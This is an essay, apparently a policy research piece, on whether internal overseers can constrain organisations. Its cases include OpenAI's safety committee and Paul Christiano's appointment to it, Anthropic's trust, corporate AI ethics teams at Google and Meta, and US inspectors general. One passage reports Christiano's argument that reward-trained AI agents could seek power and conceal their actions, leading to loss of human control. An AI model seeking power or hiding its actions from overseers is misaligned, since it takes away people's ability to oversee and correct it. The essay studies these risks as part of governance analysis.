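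The episode is evidence that a safety-minded board may be unable to remove a popular chief executive, which is about the most disruptive thing a board can do. People often cite it as proof that such a board cannot control an AI company, but postponing a model by a month would affect employees much less, and it is hard to imagine 700 of them resigning over it. The failed dismissal weakened the board's authority indirectly, because a chief executive who has survived one dismissal has less reason to fear another, and so less reason to volunteer bad news. The choice of new directors also mattered. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that they did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left.

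### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee six months later, in May 2024. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its members (OpenAI (2024)). It owes most of its current power to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both had authority over OpenAI as a charity and reviewed its plan to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company. In October 2025 they let the plan go ahead, with conditions.

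Under those conditions the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company and appoints its directors. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' interests. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safeguards up to and including "halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own rules would allow the release (80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*). Kolter, the committee's chair, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*.

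This is a real change from 2023, when the board could punish a bad decision by dismissing the person who made it. Dismissal was so disruptive that it worked badly even once. The committee can stop the decision itself. OpenAI also made these commitments to law-enforcement officials, so it would find them harder to drop than a promise in its own safety framework.

Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped to organise opposition to the restructuring, doubts that the committee will use its power. It then had four members: Kolter, a professor of machine learning; D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who dismissed Altman to stay on the board; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. Whitmer told the 80,000 Hours podcast that these volunteers would come under immense commercial pressure from the company. When the restructuring was completed, all of them except Kolter also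 sat on the company's board. People who discuss revenue as company directors may find it hard to set it aside in committee, whatever the conditions require. Kolter's two requests for delay are some evidence against Whitmer's prediction.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped to develop the technique of training language models on human feedback, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but cautioned that these numbers only expressed his own beliefs.

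He argues that companies may soon automate AI research completely, and that the automated researchers would then improve their own successors. He thinks six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. Companies also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which he argues could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. If someone builds superintelligence without better alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and says "most people could die".

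He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion" by strengthening safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about the risks. He also tried to limit the publicity value of his name, writing that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's practices and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

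Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation describes his position at the company as a non-voting observer. He also remained an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models, which is an obvious conflict of interest. The Foundation says he will recuse himself at the Center from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. That removes most of the conflict, but it also takes an experienced evaluator off the government's evaluations.

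If nobody else has joined or left, the committee now has five members. If it decides by simple majority and Christiano wants to halt a release, his vote changes the result only when the other four split evenly. If each of them independently has a 30% chance of voting to halt, that happens about 26% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, it happens about 5% of the time. His vote is therefore less likely to decide the outcome when his colleagues are very reluctant to halt a release, which is when a safety advocate would most want influence.

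Christiano's vote may be the smaller part of his influence, however. He can read a technical report and see what is missing, and until he arrived Kolter was the only AI researcher on the committee. He can therefore raise E for the whole group. He can also change his colleagues' minds. If his arguments raised each of the other four members' chance of voting to halt from 10% to 30%, the chance that at least two of them would join him would rise from about 5% to 35%.

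So far no public decision can be traced to him, or to the committee since he joined it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days before his appointment. The second pause in training began eleven days after the appointment, and news that GPT-6.1 Astra had been cancelled came a week later, but public accounts attribute these decisions to an incident and the company's own evaluations. He may have argued for either decision in private. At the time of the appointment, Kolter had made no public comment on that summer's security incidents, and OpenAI did not answer questions about his position, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

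A dispute in October could limit what the committee hears from staff. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the committee and two other oversight bodies that their former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. OpenAI defended the dismissals, alleging a "breach of trust" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). If the fear is real, it is a problem for the committee whether or not the dismissals were justified, because its members depend on staff to tell them what management leaves out, much as the old board depended on Sutskever.

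In November Christiano went further in public, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that the companies' governance was probably too immature for them to notice when things started to go wrong (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). He wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms "right now", because their security was too weak to prevent theft of the results. He thought fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

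Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view. OpenAI has announced no such halt. This reveals a gap in his authority, though it would be unfair to call it a defeat after two months on the board. The attorneys general's conditions explicitly let the committee halt a release, but Christiano is most worried about research done long before any release, and it is much less clear that the power to require safeguards extends that far.

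The interview suggests that the seat has not made Christiano more comfortable, since his estimate for the coming year rose after he joined. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found his outlook, apart from the timing, "remarkably close" to the one he might have given a decade earlier (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). A director who keeps voicing such concerns publicly may have some influence even if he loses every vote, because OpenAI would have to explain his departure if he resigned.

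### Anthropic's trustees

Safety advocates founded Anthropic and still manage it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, α, the degree to which managers and the board share goals, is high, so it matters less that the board knows less than the managers do. But α can fall. Founders who worried about AI in 2021 now have competitors, thousands of employees, and investors to satisfy, and they are poorly placed to notice if their own priorities have shifted.

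Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 partly to guard against this. The trustees hold no financial stake in the company. They own a special class of shares whose only important power is to elect directors, beginning with one and rising in stages to a majority of the board. They cannot order the company to halt a release, as OpenAI's committee can. If they disliked one, they would have to rely on the directors they had chosen or wait to choose different ones. (Their new right to request outside reviews helps them to find out about a problem but does not let them stop anything.)

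The trustees' early appointees were not safety specialists. In 2024 they chose Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent, and in 2025 Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. People with that experience may stand up to a chief executive better than a researcher would, and they do not owe their careers to Anthropic. But they probably have to take management's word on technical questions more often than Christiano would. He was one of the first trustees but left in April 2024 to work for the government. He has now held a post with each company's nearest equivalent to an independent check.

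Anthropic's rules also allow a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust, and so take away the trustees' power, without the trustees' consent. The trust is fairly safe as long as the founders and sympathetic investors hold enough votes to block such a change, but that makes it depend on the people it exists to check. Selling shares to the public could weaken even that protection if the new owners' votes count towards the supermajority.

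## What can ethics teams in technology companies change?

Directors like Christiano can at least vote on whether to halt a release. Most safety-minded insiders work several levels lower, many of them on what technology companies call AI ethics or responsible AI teams. These teams test products for bias, false information and harmful content, and advise the product teams that build and launch them. They seldom deal with catastrophic risks, so evidence about them applies only partly to safety staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. But researchers have much more evidence about ethics teams than about those staff, because they have been interviewing members of ethics teams since about 2019.

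### Who decides, and who finds out late

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. They had approached more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. It is hard to say which way this skews the results, because frustrated people may be more willing to talk, but those with the worst experiences may have signed stricter agreements.

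The ethics staff mostly found their colleagues friendly, but met resistance when their advice threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the schedule and the money, and product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when the remaining choices were a rushed fix or a delay. Advice at the design stage worked better. Ethics staff often failed the first step of the four-step test because they did not learn of the risk in time.

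The second step, speaking up, was personally risky. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Dave, had started the ethics work at his company. He left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch, with nothing to protect him if he did. Others learned to be diplomatic. One very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Frequent reorganisations kept breaking up the relationships this diplomacy depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

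Ali and her co-authors also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about this. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some ethics teams never get to argue their case to product managers.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, looked more closely at what happens after an ethics team finds a problem. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. The interviewees had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. They could describe their measurements at length, but often knew little about how product teams then made decisions. One applied scientist, whose company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, recalled being told for a major launch that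 the team had three months and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

Another interviewee's team had added a fairness measure to the system their company used to compare versions of a product. Engineers could now see the figure whenever they ran a comparison, but the team still had to get them to act on it. Several interviewees thought product managers should decide, since somebody has to weigh fairness against cost and usefulness. That is reasonable if product managers also answer for the harm, but these interviews give little reason to believe they do.

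### What has changed since 2023

Both studies describe the industry in 2022 and 2023, and it has since become more professional. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, fairness testing usually depended on a motivated individual or followed a public embarrassment. Many practitioners in studies published since 2023 reported established procedures and specialised jobs, and some had good documentation as one of their performance targets.

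Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. This figure counts papers that mention the complaint, so it does not show how many companies deserve it. The evidence is also mostly what people told interviewers, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Compliance and ethics officers in other industries, by contrast, have been around long enough for statistical comparisons. Still, the complaint has not faded from the recent papers, which suggests that better procedures have not solved the problem.

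Better tools can also make matters worse. One study that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that many practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify the model with the ones they picked.

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product jobs, with funding from Google. The product managers described themselves as guardrails who uphold standards set by senior management, whereas ethics staff tend to see them as gatekeepers who decide what ships. Some product managers assumed that another team had already checked whether a product was responsible. An ethics specialist can therefore put a lot of effort into persuading a product manager who believes someone else makes the real decision.

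In the survey, 47% of respondents said they had taken steps to protect data privacy, which one person can do without approval. Only 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing, which means trying to make a tool misbehave. Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing. The researchers describe this as making it 14 times more likely, which overstates the result. If 5% of people without a policy do such testing, multiplying their odds by 14 gives about 42%, or roughly eight times as many. Companies that write a policy probably also care more about testing, so the policy itself may explain only part of the difference.

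Smith and colleagues classify delaying a launch, like conducting audits, as an action that requires support from superiors. But delays weren't among the eight practices in their survey, so it doesn't measure how often product managers delay launches.

Some recent evidence also suggests that losing repeatedly discourages people. A participant in the interview study *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described getting "tired of bringing up fairness" when every meeting ended with targets and deadlines. An ethics specialist who feels this way may stay in her job for years but object less and less often.

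### Why companies accept quick fixes and refuse delays

Product teams readily adopt a tool that fits into their existing work. They also accept what people interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues called band-aid solutions, such as a list of forbidden words added shortly before a public demonstration. At one company, such a list broke other systems. A delay, by contrast, makes the product team miss a target it has promised to meet this quarter, while the harm the delay would prevent is uncertain and falls mostly on other people.

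Some invented numbers show how far this can go without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose that each week of delay costs a company $1 million. A flaw in its product will do $20 million of harm on average, of which the company itself bears $5 million through lawsuits and lost customers. A word filter takes one week to build and prevents 40% of the harm. Retraining the model takes eight weeks and prevents 90%. The net benefits, in millions of dollars, are:

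| | For the company | For everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 1 | 0.4 × 20 − 1 = 7 |
| Retraining | 0.9 × 5 − 8 = −3.5 | 0.9 × 20 − 8 = 10 |

The company builds the filter, although retraining would be better overall. It would prefer retraining only if it bore more than 70% of the harm. If retraining took twelve weeks, however, the filter would be better overall.

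This also helps explain why legal arguments are so effective. Legal liability moves harm from the right-hand column to the left-hand one. One of Ahlawat's interviewees said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any amount of disagreement from executives. Another said there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done when there was no legal risk and the work conflicted strongly with the product's success.

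An ethics team can try to show that the company itself will lose money if it doesn't act. But a former intern told Ali and colleagues that at his company this meant proving that inaction would cost more than action, and he never saw anyone produce evidence that concrete. The product team didn't need comparable proof to go ahead, so uncertainty about the costs made a launch more likely.

### Google's review of Bard

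Google released Bard, its first public rival to ChatGPT, to some users on 21 March 2023. The New York Times reported that two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group had recommended blocking the release (*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, carried by Communications Today). People familiar with the process said that Jen Gennai, the group's director, removed the recommendation from the reviewers' risk evaluation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg reported that she overruled the evaluation (*Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, 2023, carried by Insurance Journal).

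Gennai disputed this. She said the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document. She then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided on a limited launch with disclaimers and stronger guardrails. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority and that it had made the launch a limited experiment because of these debates.

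Even by Gennai's account, the reviewers' job was to list risks for other people to weigh. If the senior leaders saw the list without the recommendation, they would not have learned from it that the people who had examined Bard most carefully for harm thought it was not ready. They may have known anyway, since employees testing the chatbot had reported that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and nearly 7,000 people had viewed an internal message asking Google not to launch it.

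The pressure came from above Gennai. She told her staff that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had informed research and safety executives that AI releases were the company's priority. In December 2022 she had suggested to her group that a fairness score of "80, 85 percent" might be enough for a launch, though child safety would still require 100%. The reviewers did not stop Bard, but the debate they started probably made the launch smaller and more cautious. Google has an interest in saying so, but it wanted to catch up with ChatGPT quickly and had little other reason to limit Bard's audience.

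### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. According to the document, which was more than 200 pages long, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and that such conversations should never have been allowed.

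The report does not reveal whether the chief ethicist noticed these passages, objected to them or agreed with them. Someone who approves a 200-page document may well miss a few lines. But in that case, Meta's other staff could learn very little from the approval, and it may have reassured them that somebody had checked. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), from a US senator to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the company had retracted them only once they became public.

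Other Meta employees had objected much earlier. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report, describes internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that offering adults romantic chatbots that portrayed minors was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block them. In March another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

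Meta accused the state of cherry-picking, and on one point the documents support the company. According to a message from February 2024, Zuckerberg thought, as Sinha and Davis did, that adults should not be able to use underage characters for romance. He also wanted to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers. The safety staff seem to have won the argument on both questions. Yet in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found sexualised underage characters among Meta's chatbots, and bots that engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages. Insiders can therefore win an internal argument and still see little change in the product if nobody builds or enforces the restriction.

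In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it had a new version. By then it had faced press reports, anger in Congress and a lawsuit about to go to trial. New Mexico later won that lawsuit before a jury under consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026), though the case covered much more than chatbots. Staff had asked for parental controls, a milder measure, almost two years before Meta removed access. Outside pressure explains the timing better than the staff's arguments do.

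### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

The third dispute was about a research paper, so no launch depended on it directly. But Google still intervened, even though ethics staff normally control research and measurement.

Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They warned about energy use, bias in training data too large to check, and text fluent enough to mislead people. They also argued that the industry was neglecting other kinds of research. Google already used such a model in its search engine. Fortune (2020) reported that both sides agree the company asked her to withdraw the paper. She set conditions and said she would leave at a later date if Google didn't meet them. Google declined and ended her employment at once.

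Gebru said Google had forced her out. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, called her departure a resignation and wrote to staff, "We accept and respect her decision" (VentureBeat quotes his email). He said the paper ignored too much relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the team had given reviewers only a day before submitting it.

The complaint about timing is fair if it is accurate. The complaint about missing research is less convincing. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found 128 references in a draft and some discussion of the work Dean mentioned. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Gaps in a literature review are also usually a reason to revise a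 paper, and it is unclear why these required withdrawing it.

More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter, and the company later pledged to double its ethics staff. But the episode also made speaking up look more dangerous. Many of the people Ali and her co-authors interviewed cited what happened to Gebru as evidence of the risk they ran. According to DatacenterDynamics, Gebru told colleagues that change would not come from within and that they should look for ways to apply outside pressure.

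### Successes that nobody sees

All three disputes became public because something had gone wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often ethics teams get their way. In 2020 Google announced a chatbot called Meena and then judged it too risky to release, three people with knowledge of the process told the New York Times. Those who favoured caution prevailed, and outsiders learned why only because journalists later found out. Nobody can count the harm this decision may have prevented, but its commercial cost was easier to see after ChatGPT appeared. Insurance Journal reports that employees on Google's product teams tended to mention the company's commitment to ethics when looking for a reason it had fallen behind.

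Smaller successes are even harder to see from outside. The more established teams that Ahlawat and her co-authors studied had built shared filters for harmful content, and their companies required documentation and reviews before a release. Some reviews led to changes that a product team had to make before launch. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests. The product team kept the feature that allowed them but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere, which a customer would not notice.

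This makes the teams easy to cut. Managers looking for savings can see what a team costs, but they have to rely on the team's own account of what it prevented. Several of Ahlawat's interviewees lost their jobs before the study began or after their interviews. Microsoft laid off what remained of its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, weeks after launching its Bing chatbot, though the company's chief responsible AI officer said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. OpenAI has also broken up safety teams.

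Outsiders should not assume that a quiet ethics team is succeeding, because a team that changes nothing would be quiet too. Companies with formal release reviews could resolve some of this uncertainty, because they already have records of what reviewers requested and how product teams responded. Even a yearly count of the changes requested and the number made before launch would be better evidence than most of what is available now.

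## Do inspectors general and internal rights offices change what agencies do?

US federal agencies publish some kinds of records that technology companies keep private. Most large agencies have an *inspector general*, who audits and investigates the agency from inside and reports to both its head and Congress. Some also have a smaller office that advises them on civil rights or privacy. These officials mostly deal with fraud, waste and abuse of power, and few work on AI. But like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, they work inside an organisation they cannot command, and researchers have decades of evidence about what happens when they object.

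### What an inspector general can do

Before the Inspector General Act of 1978, an agency's auditors often worked for the managers whose programmes they audited. The Act separated auditors from those managers. By July 2026, 70 federal bodies had inspectors general under this or similar laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The president nominates half of them, including those at the big departments, and the Senate confirms them. The heads of the smaller agencies appoint most of the rest. All are supposed to be chosen for their integrity and their skill in a field such as auditing or law, regardless of party.

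An inspector general may start a review because a law requires it, Congress asks for it, or she thinks something is wrong. Employees can bring her complaints, and she has to protect their identities. She can read the agency's records, subpoena documents, question people under oath, and hire her own staff. The agency's head can't forbid an audit, except in some cases involving national security.

The inspector general then sends her findings and recommendations to the agency's head, and usually has to publish an audit within three days of submitting it. Twice a year she reports on her office's work, including recommendations the agency has not carried out. The agency's head may add comments to this report but must pass it to Congress unaltered within 30 days. If she reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, he must pass that report to Congress within seven days.

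An inspector general cannot make her agency act on her findings. Its head can reject a recommendation, or accept it and do nothing. In the four-step test, she does well at the steps where corporate ethics staff often fail, because she can investigate without being invited and objecting is her job. But an audit normally examines something the agency is already doing, so she often learns of a risk too late to prevent the first harm. To prevail, she needs the agency's head to agree with her or Congress to press him.

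### What the counts leave out

The watchdog group POGO cites a 2023 report in which the inspectors general's own council put the return on their work at 20 to one. Figures like this depend heavily on potential savings, meaning money that agencies could save or recover if they followed the inspectors general's recommendations. If an agency ignores a recommendation worth $1 billion, it saves none of that money.

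Counting accepted recommendations is not much better. Suppose one inspector general makes 100 recommendations. The agency accepts 90 and carries out 60, but its managers had already planned 45 of those. A second inspector general makes 40, most of them unwelcome. Her agency accepts 20 and carries out 18, three of which it had already planned. The acceptance rates are 90% and 50%, but each inspector general brought about 15 changes. An inspector general could also raise the acceptance rate by recommending what managers already meant to do.

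The recommendations left open are just as hard to interpret. Some need money that only Congress can provide, some are bad ideas, and some are open because the agency hopes they will be forgotten. A new form also counts as much as the end of an abusive practice, and the counts leave out anything managers decided not to do because they expected an audit. We have to look at particular reviews to find out whether inspectors general have influence.

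### Reviews of national security programmes

In *Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013), Sinnar examined five inspector general reviews of counterterrorism practices at the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments and the CIA. Such practices are hard to oversee because courts and Congress often hesitate to interfere in national security and much of the evidence is secret. She found that the reviews varied a lot in independence and rigour. The best ones revealed information the public could not have learned otherwise, identified violations of the law that no court had examined, and criticised some conduct that was not clearly illegal. But even these mostly led to no remedy for the victims and no consequences for senior officials, and they left agencies with much the same discretion as before.

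The FBI can use national security letters to demand certain personal records, for instance from a phone company or bank, without asking a judge. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that agents had repeatedly broken the rules for these letters and that the FBI had told Congress about far fewer letters than it had issued. The FBI set up a compliance office, tightened its procedures and stopped using a kind of emergency letter that had no proper legal basis, but it kept the power to issue national security letters without a judge's approval.

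### The CIA's interrogation programme

In November 2002 a prisoner named Gul Rahman died in a secret CIA prison in Afghanistan. The CIA's head of operations told the agency's inspector general, John Helgerson, about the death, and two months later told him that interrogators had used unauthorised methods on another prisoner. Some employees separately told Helgerson's office that they feared the agency was violating human rights. Helgerson could investigate these reports himself, unlike the officials who answer messages in the State Department's dissent channel.

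His staff interviewed more than 100 people, collected 38,000 pages of documents and watched videotapes of interrogations. Their report, finished in May 2004, found that interrogators had waterboarded two prisoners, Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times in August 2002 and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed 183 times in March 2003. (In waterboarding, an interrogator pours water over the covered face of a bound prisoner, who feels that he is drowning.) The Justice Department had approved the method, but the CIA had used it more often and with much more water than the department's lawyers had been led to expect. Interrogators had also threatened a prisoner with a handgun and a power drill, which nobody had approved. The lawyers had never settled whether the programme broke a treaty that forbids cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment.

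Within weeks, the CIA's director, George Tenet, suspended the harsh methods. The report clearly contributed, because Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department office that had approved the programme, cited the report's findings when he advised the CIA to stop waterboarding until lawyers had reviewed it again. But photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, had appeared at the end of April, and Goldsmith already doubted some of his predecessors' legal work. Tenet might well have suspended the programme that summer even without Helgerson's report.

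The suspension did not last. In July, senior officials approved most of the methods for a newly captured prisoner. In May 2005 the Justice Department issued new opinions that allowed 13 methods, including waterboarding. Drawing on Helgerson's report, the department set stricter limits and required closer medical supervision, but it decided the treaty question in the CIA's favour. The CIA stopped waterboarding after March 2003, more than a year before the report, so the report can't explain why. Interrogators kept using other harsh methods until 2007, and the programme did not formally end until President Obama abolished it in January 2009.

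Helgerson got the CIA to follow clearer rules, and probably spared some prisoners the worst treatment others had suffered. He didn't get it to reconsider whether to run such a programme at all, which was a decision for the White House. Someone who thought the programme was wrong might regret the improvement, because officials could defend a regulated programme more easily than a chaotic one. A safety officer is in a similar position when she adds safeguards to a release she would rather have stopped.

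Few people faced consequences. One CIA contractor went to prison for beating a detainee who then died, but prosecutors charged no senior official. Helgerson came under pressure in 2007, when a later CIA director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into the inspector general's office after officers complained that it had treated them unfairly. Secrecy also weakened Helgerson's best means of influence, his report. Only a few members of Congress could read it in 2004, and the public saw little of it until August 2009, after the programme had ended.

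### Offices that give advice

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 and gave it an Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties. Like an inspector general, the office investigates complaints, but it also advises on policies while the department is still writing them. Margo Schlanger, a law professor, led it in 2010 and 2011. *Offices of Goodness* (Schlanger 2014) uses it as the main example of an office that exists to promote a value its agency might otherwise neglect. "Goodness" is her deliberately vague name for that value, which could be privacy, civil rights or, presumably, safety.

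Such an office can join working groups, comment on drafts, train staff, look into complaints and report to Congress. Sometimes a document needs its approval before going out, so it can delay the document. It usually can't overrule the people who run the agency's operations. Schlanger's 2013 draft of *Offices of Goodness* describes two ways such an office can fail. It can become impotent, or it can be captured and come to think like everyone else in the agency.

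Avoiding one of these dangers tends to bring on the other. Colleagues will show an early draft to an official they trust to be helpful. If she objects to most of what she sees, they will show her less, and soon she will learn about policies only when it is too late to change them. So she becomes selective about which objections she raises, which looks a lot like good judgement to outsiders and perhaps to her. She drops an objection that she would probably lose, then one that would annoy somebody she needs next month, and after a few years she may no longer notice the things she used to object to.

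One of Schlanger's cases shows why it is hard to tell whether an office honestly agrees with its agency or has been captured by it. Border officers claimed the right to search travellers' laptops without any suspicion. In an assessment whose summary came out in 2013, the civil rights office concluded that requiring suspicion would hinder officers without doing much for civil liberties. The office may have honestly believed this, and the courts had given border officers a lot of latitude, but a captured office would have reached the same conclusion.

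The other case involved Border Patrol agents who interpreted for local police when police stopped Spanish speakers, some of whom then ended up in deportation proceedings. An immigrants' rights group filed a formal complaint, and in 2012 the Border Patrol told its agents to refer such requests to other interpreters. The people inside who wanted a change could point to the complaint from outside. Schlanger thinks an office needs this kind of support, whether from Congress, the White House, the courts, other agencies or campaigners, to keep both its influence and its commitment.

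Adrian Vermeule, another law professor, was more impressed by what such offices achieve. In a review for the online journal Jotwell, he argued that agencies often ignore rights because nobody involved has thought of them, and that one person whose job is to raise them can make a surprising difference. He conceded that she may be helpless if the abuse is deliberate. This distinction seems right to me, and it matters for AI companies too. A safety officer can do a lot when a busy team has forgotten to run a test, but much less when the chief executive has knowingly chosen a risky launch date.

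Sinnar (2015), in *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive*, was less hopeful about advisers. She compared the Homeland Security office with the Justice Department's inspector general and an independent civil liberties board, and argued that reviewers who are more removed from an agency's decisions have a better chance of changing its policy. Advisers can improve a policy at the margins, but their advice doesn't give senior officials a political reason to reconsider it. Reviewers can sometimes create that reason by telling Congress and the public what they found. She also found that the Homeland Security office had turned part of its work with minority communities, which was meant for hearing their concerns about rights, into support for counterterrorism.

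The comparison covers only three institutions, and any such comparison favors reviewers because they publish their successes, while advisers' successes are rarely visible. But the drift Sinnar describes is more than a lack of visible success, and Schlanger's account would lead us to expect it in an office that depends on its colleagues' goodwill.

### The removals of 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after his second inauguration, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general. They received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies cut off their access to computers and buildings. The Inspector General Act lets a president remove inspectors general but requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason for each removal. Trump gave neither, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, which tracks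 the lawsuit eight of them filed.

In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that President Trump had broken the law when he fired the inspectors general, but she refused to reinstate them. If she had, he could have given notice and removed them again a month later. Their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm," she wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). The ruling shows how little the law protected them. It guaranteed a warning to Congress, which would have helped only if Congress had been willing to use the 30 days to defend them.

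Reyes put off the remaining questions, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court had decided Trump v. Slaughter, a case about the removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court has since ruled, and by November 2026 an appeals court was considering what the decision meant for members of two government boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). The Clearinghouse still lists the inspectors general's suit as ongoing.

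According to Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, a 2026 commentary, Trump has removed about 20 inspectors general in his second term. The Senate has confirmed eight of his nominees, several of them with close ties to the president or their agency's head. One, at the Department of Health and Human Services, has described his role as investigating "to support the initiatives of President Trump". The new inspector general at the Defense Department froze a staff proposal to review military strikes on boats suspected of smuggling drugs because he wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that the review could become political.

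But some inspectors general still investigate senior officials. Most of the posts that require Senate confirmation are vacant, and a 2022 law limits who can fill them temporarily, so career officials run many of the offices. At the request of leading senators from both parties, an acting inspector general completed a very critical report on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal. Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security inspector general, whom Trump appointed in his first term, investigated a $220 million advertising campaign run by the department's secretary, Kristi Noem. In March 2026 he told Congress that her team had "systematically obstructed" his office. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the department had denied or withdrawn the office's access to at least eight databases.

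Noem lost her job over the campaign soon afterwards, but Executive Functions suggests that the White House wanted her gone anyway, which would make her removal less of a success for Cuffari than it looks. In both of these cases, an inspector general succeeded when somebody more powerful wanted the same thing. The work is still useful, because powerful people often need evidence before they can act.

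### What happened to the Homeland Security office

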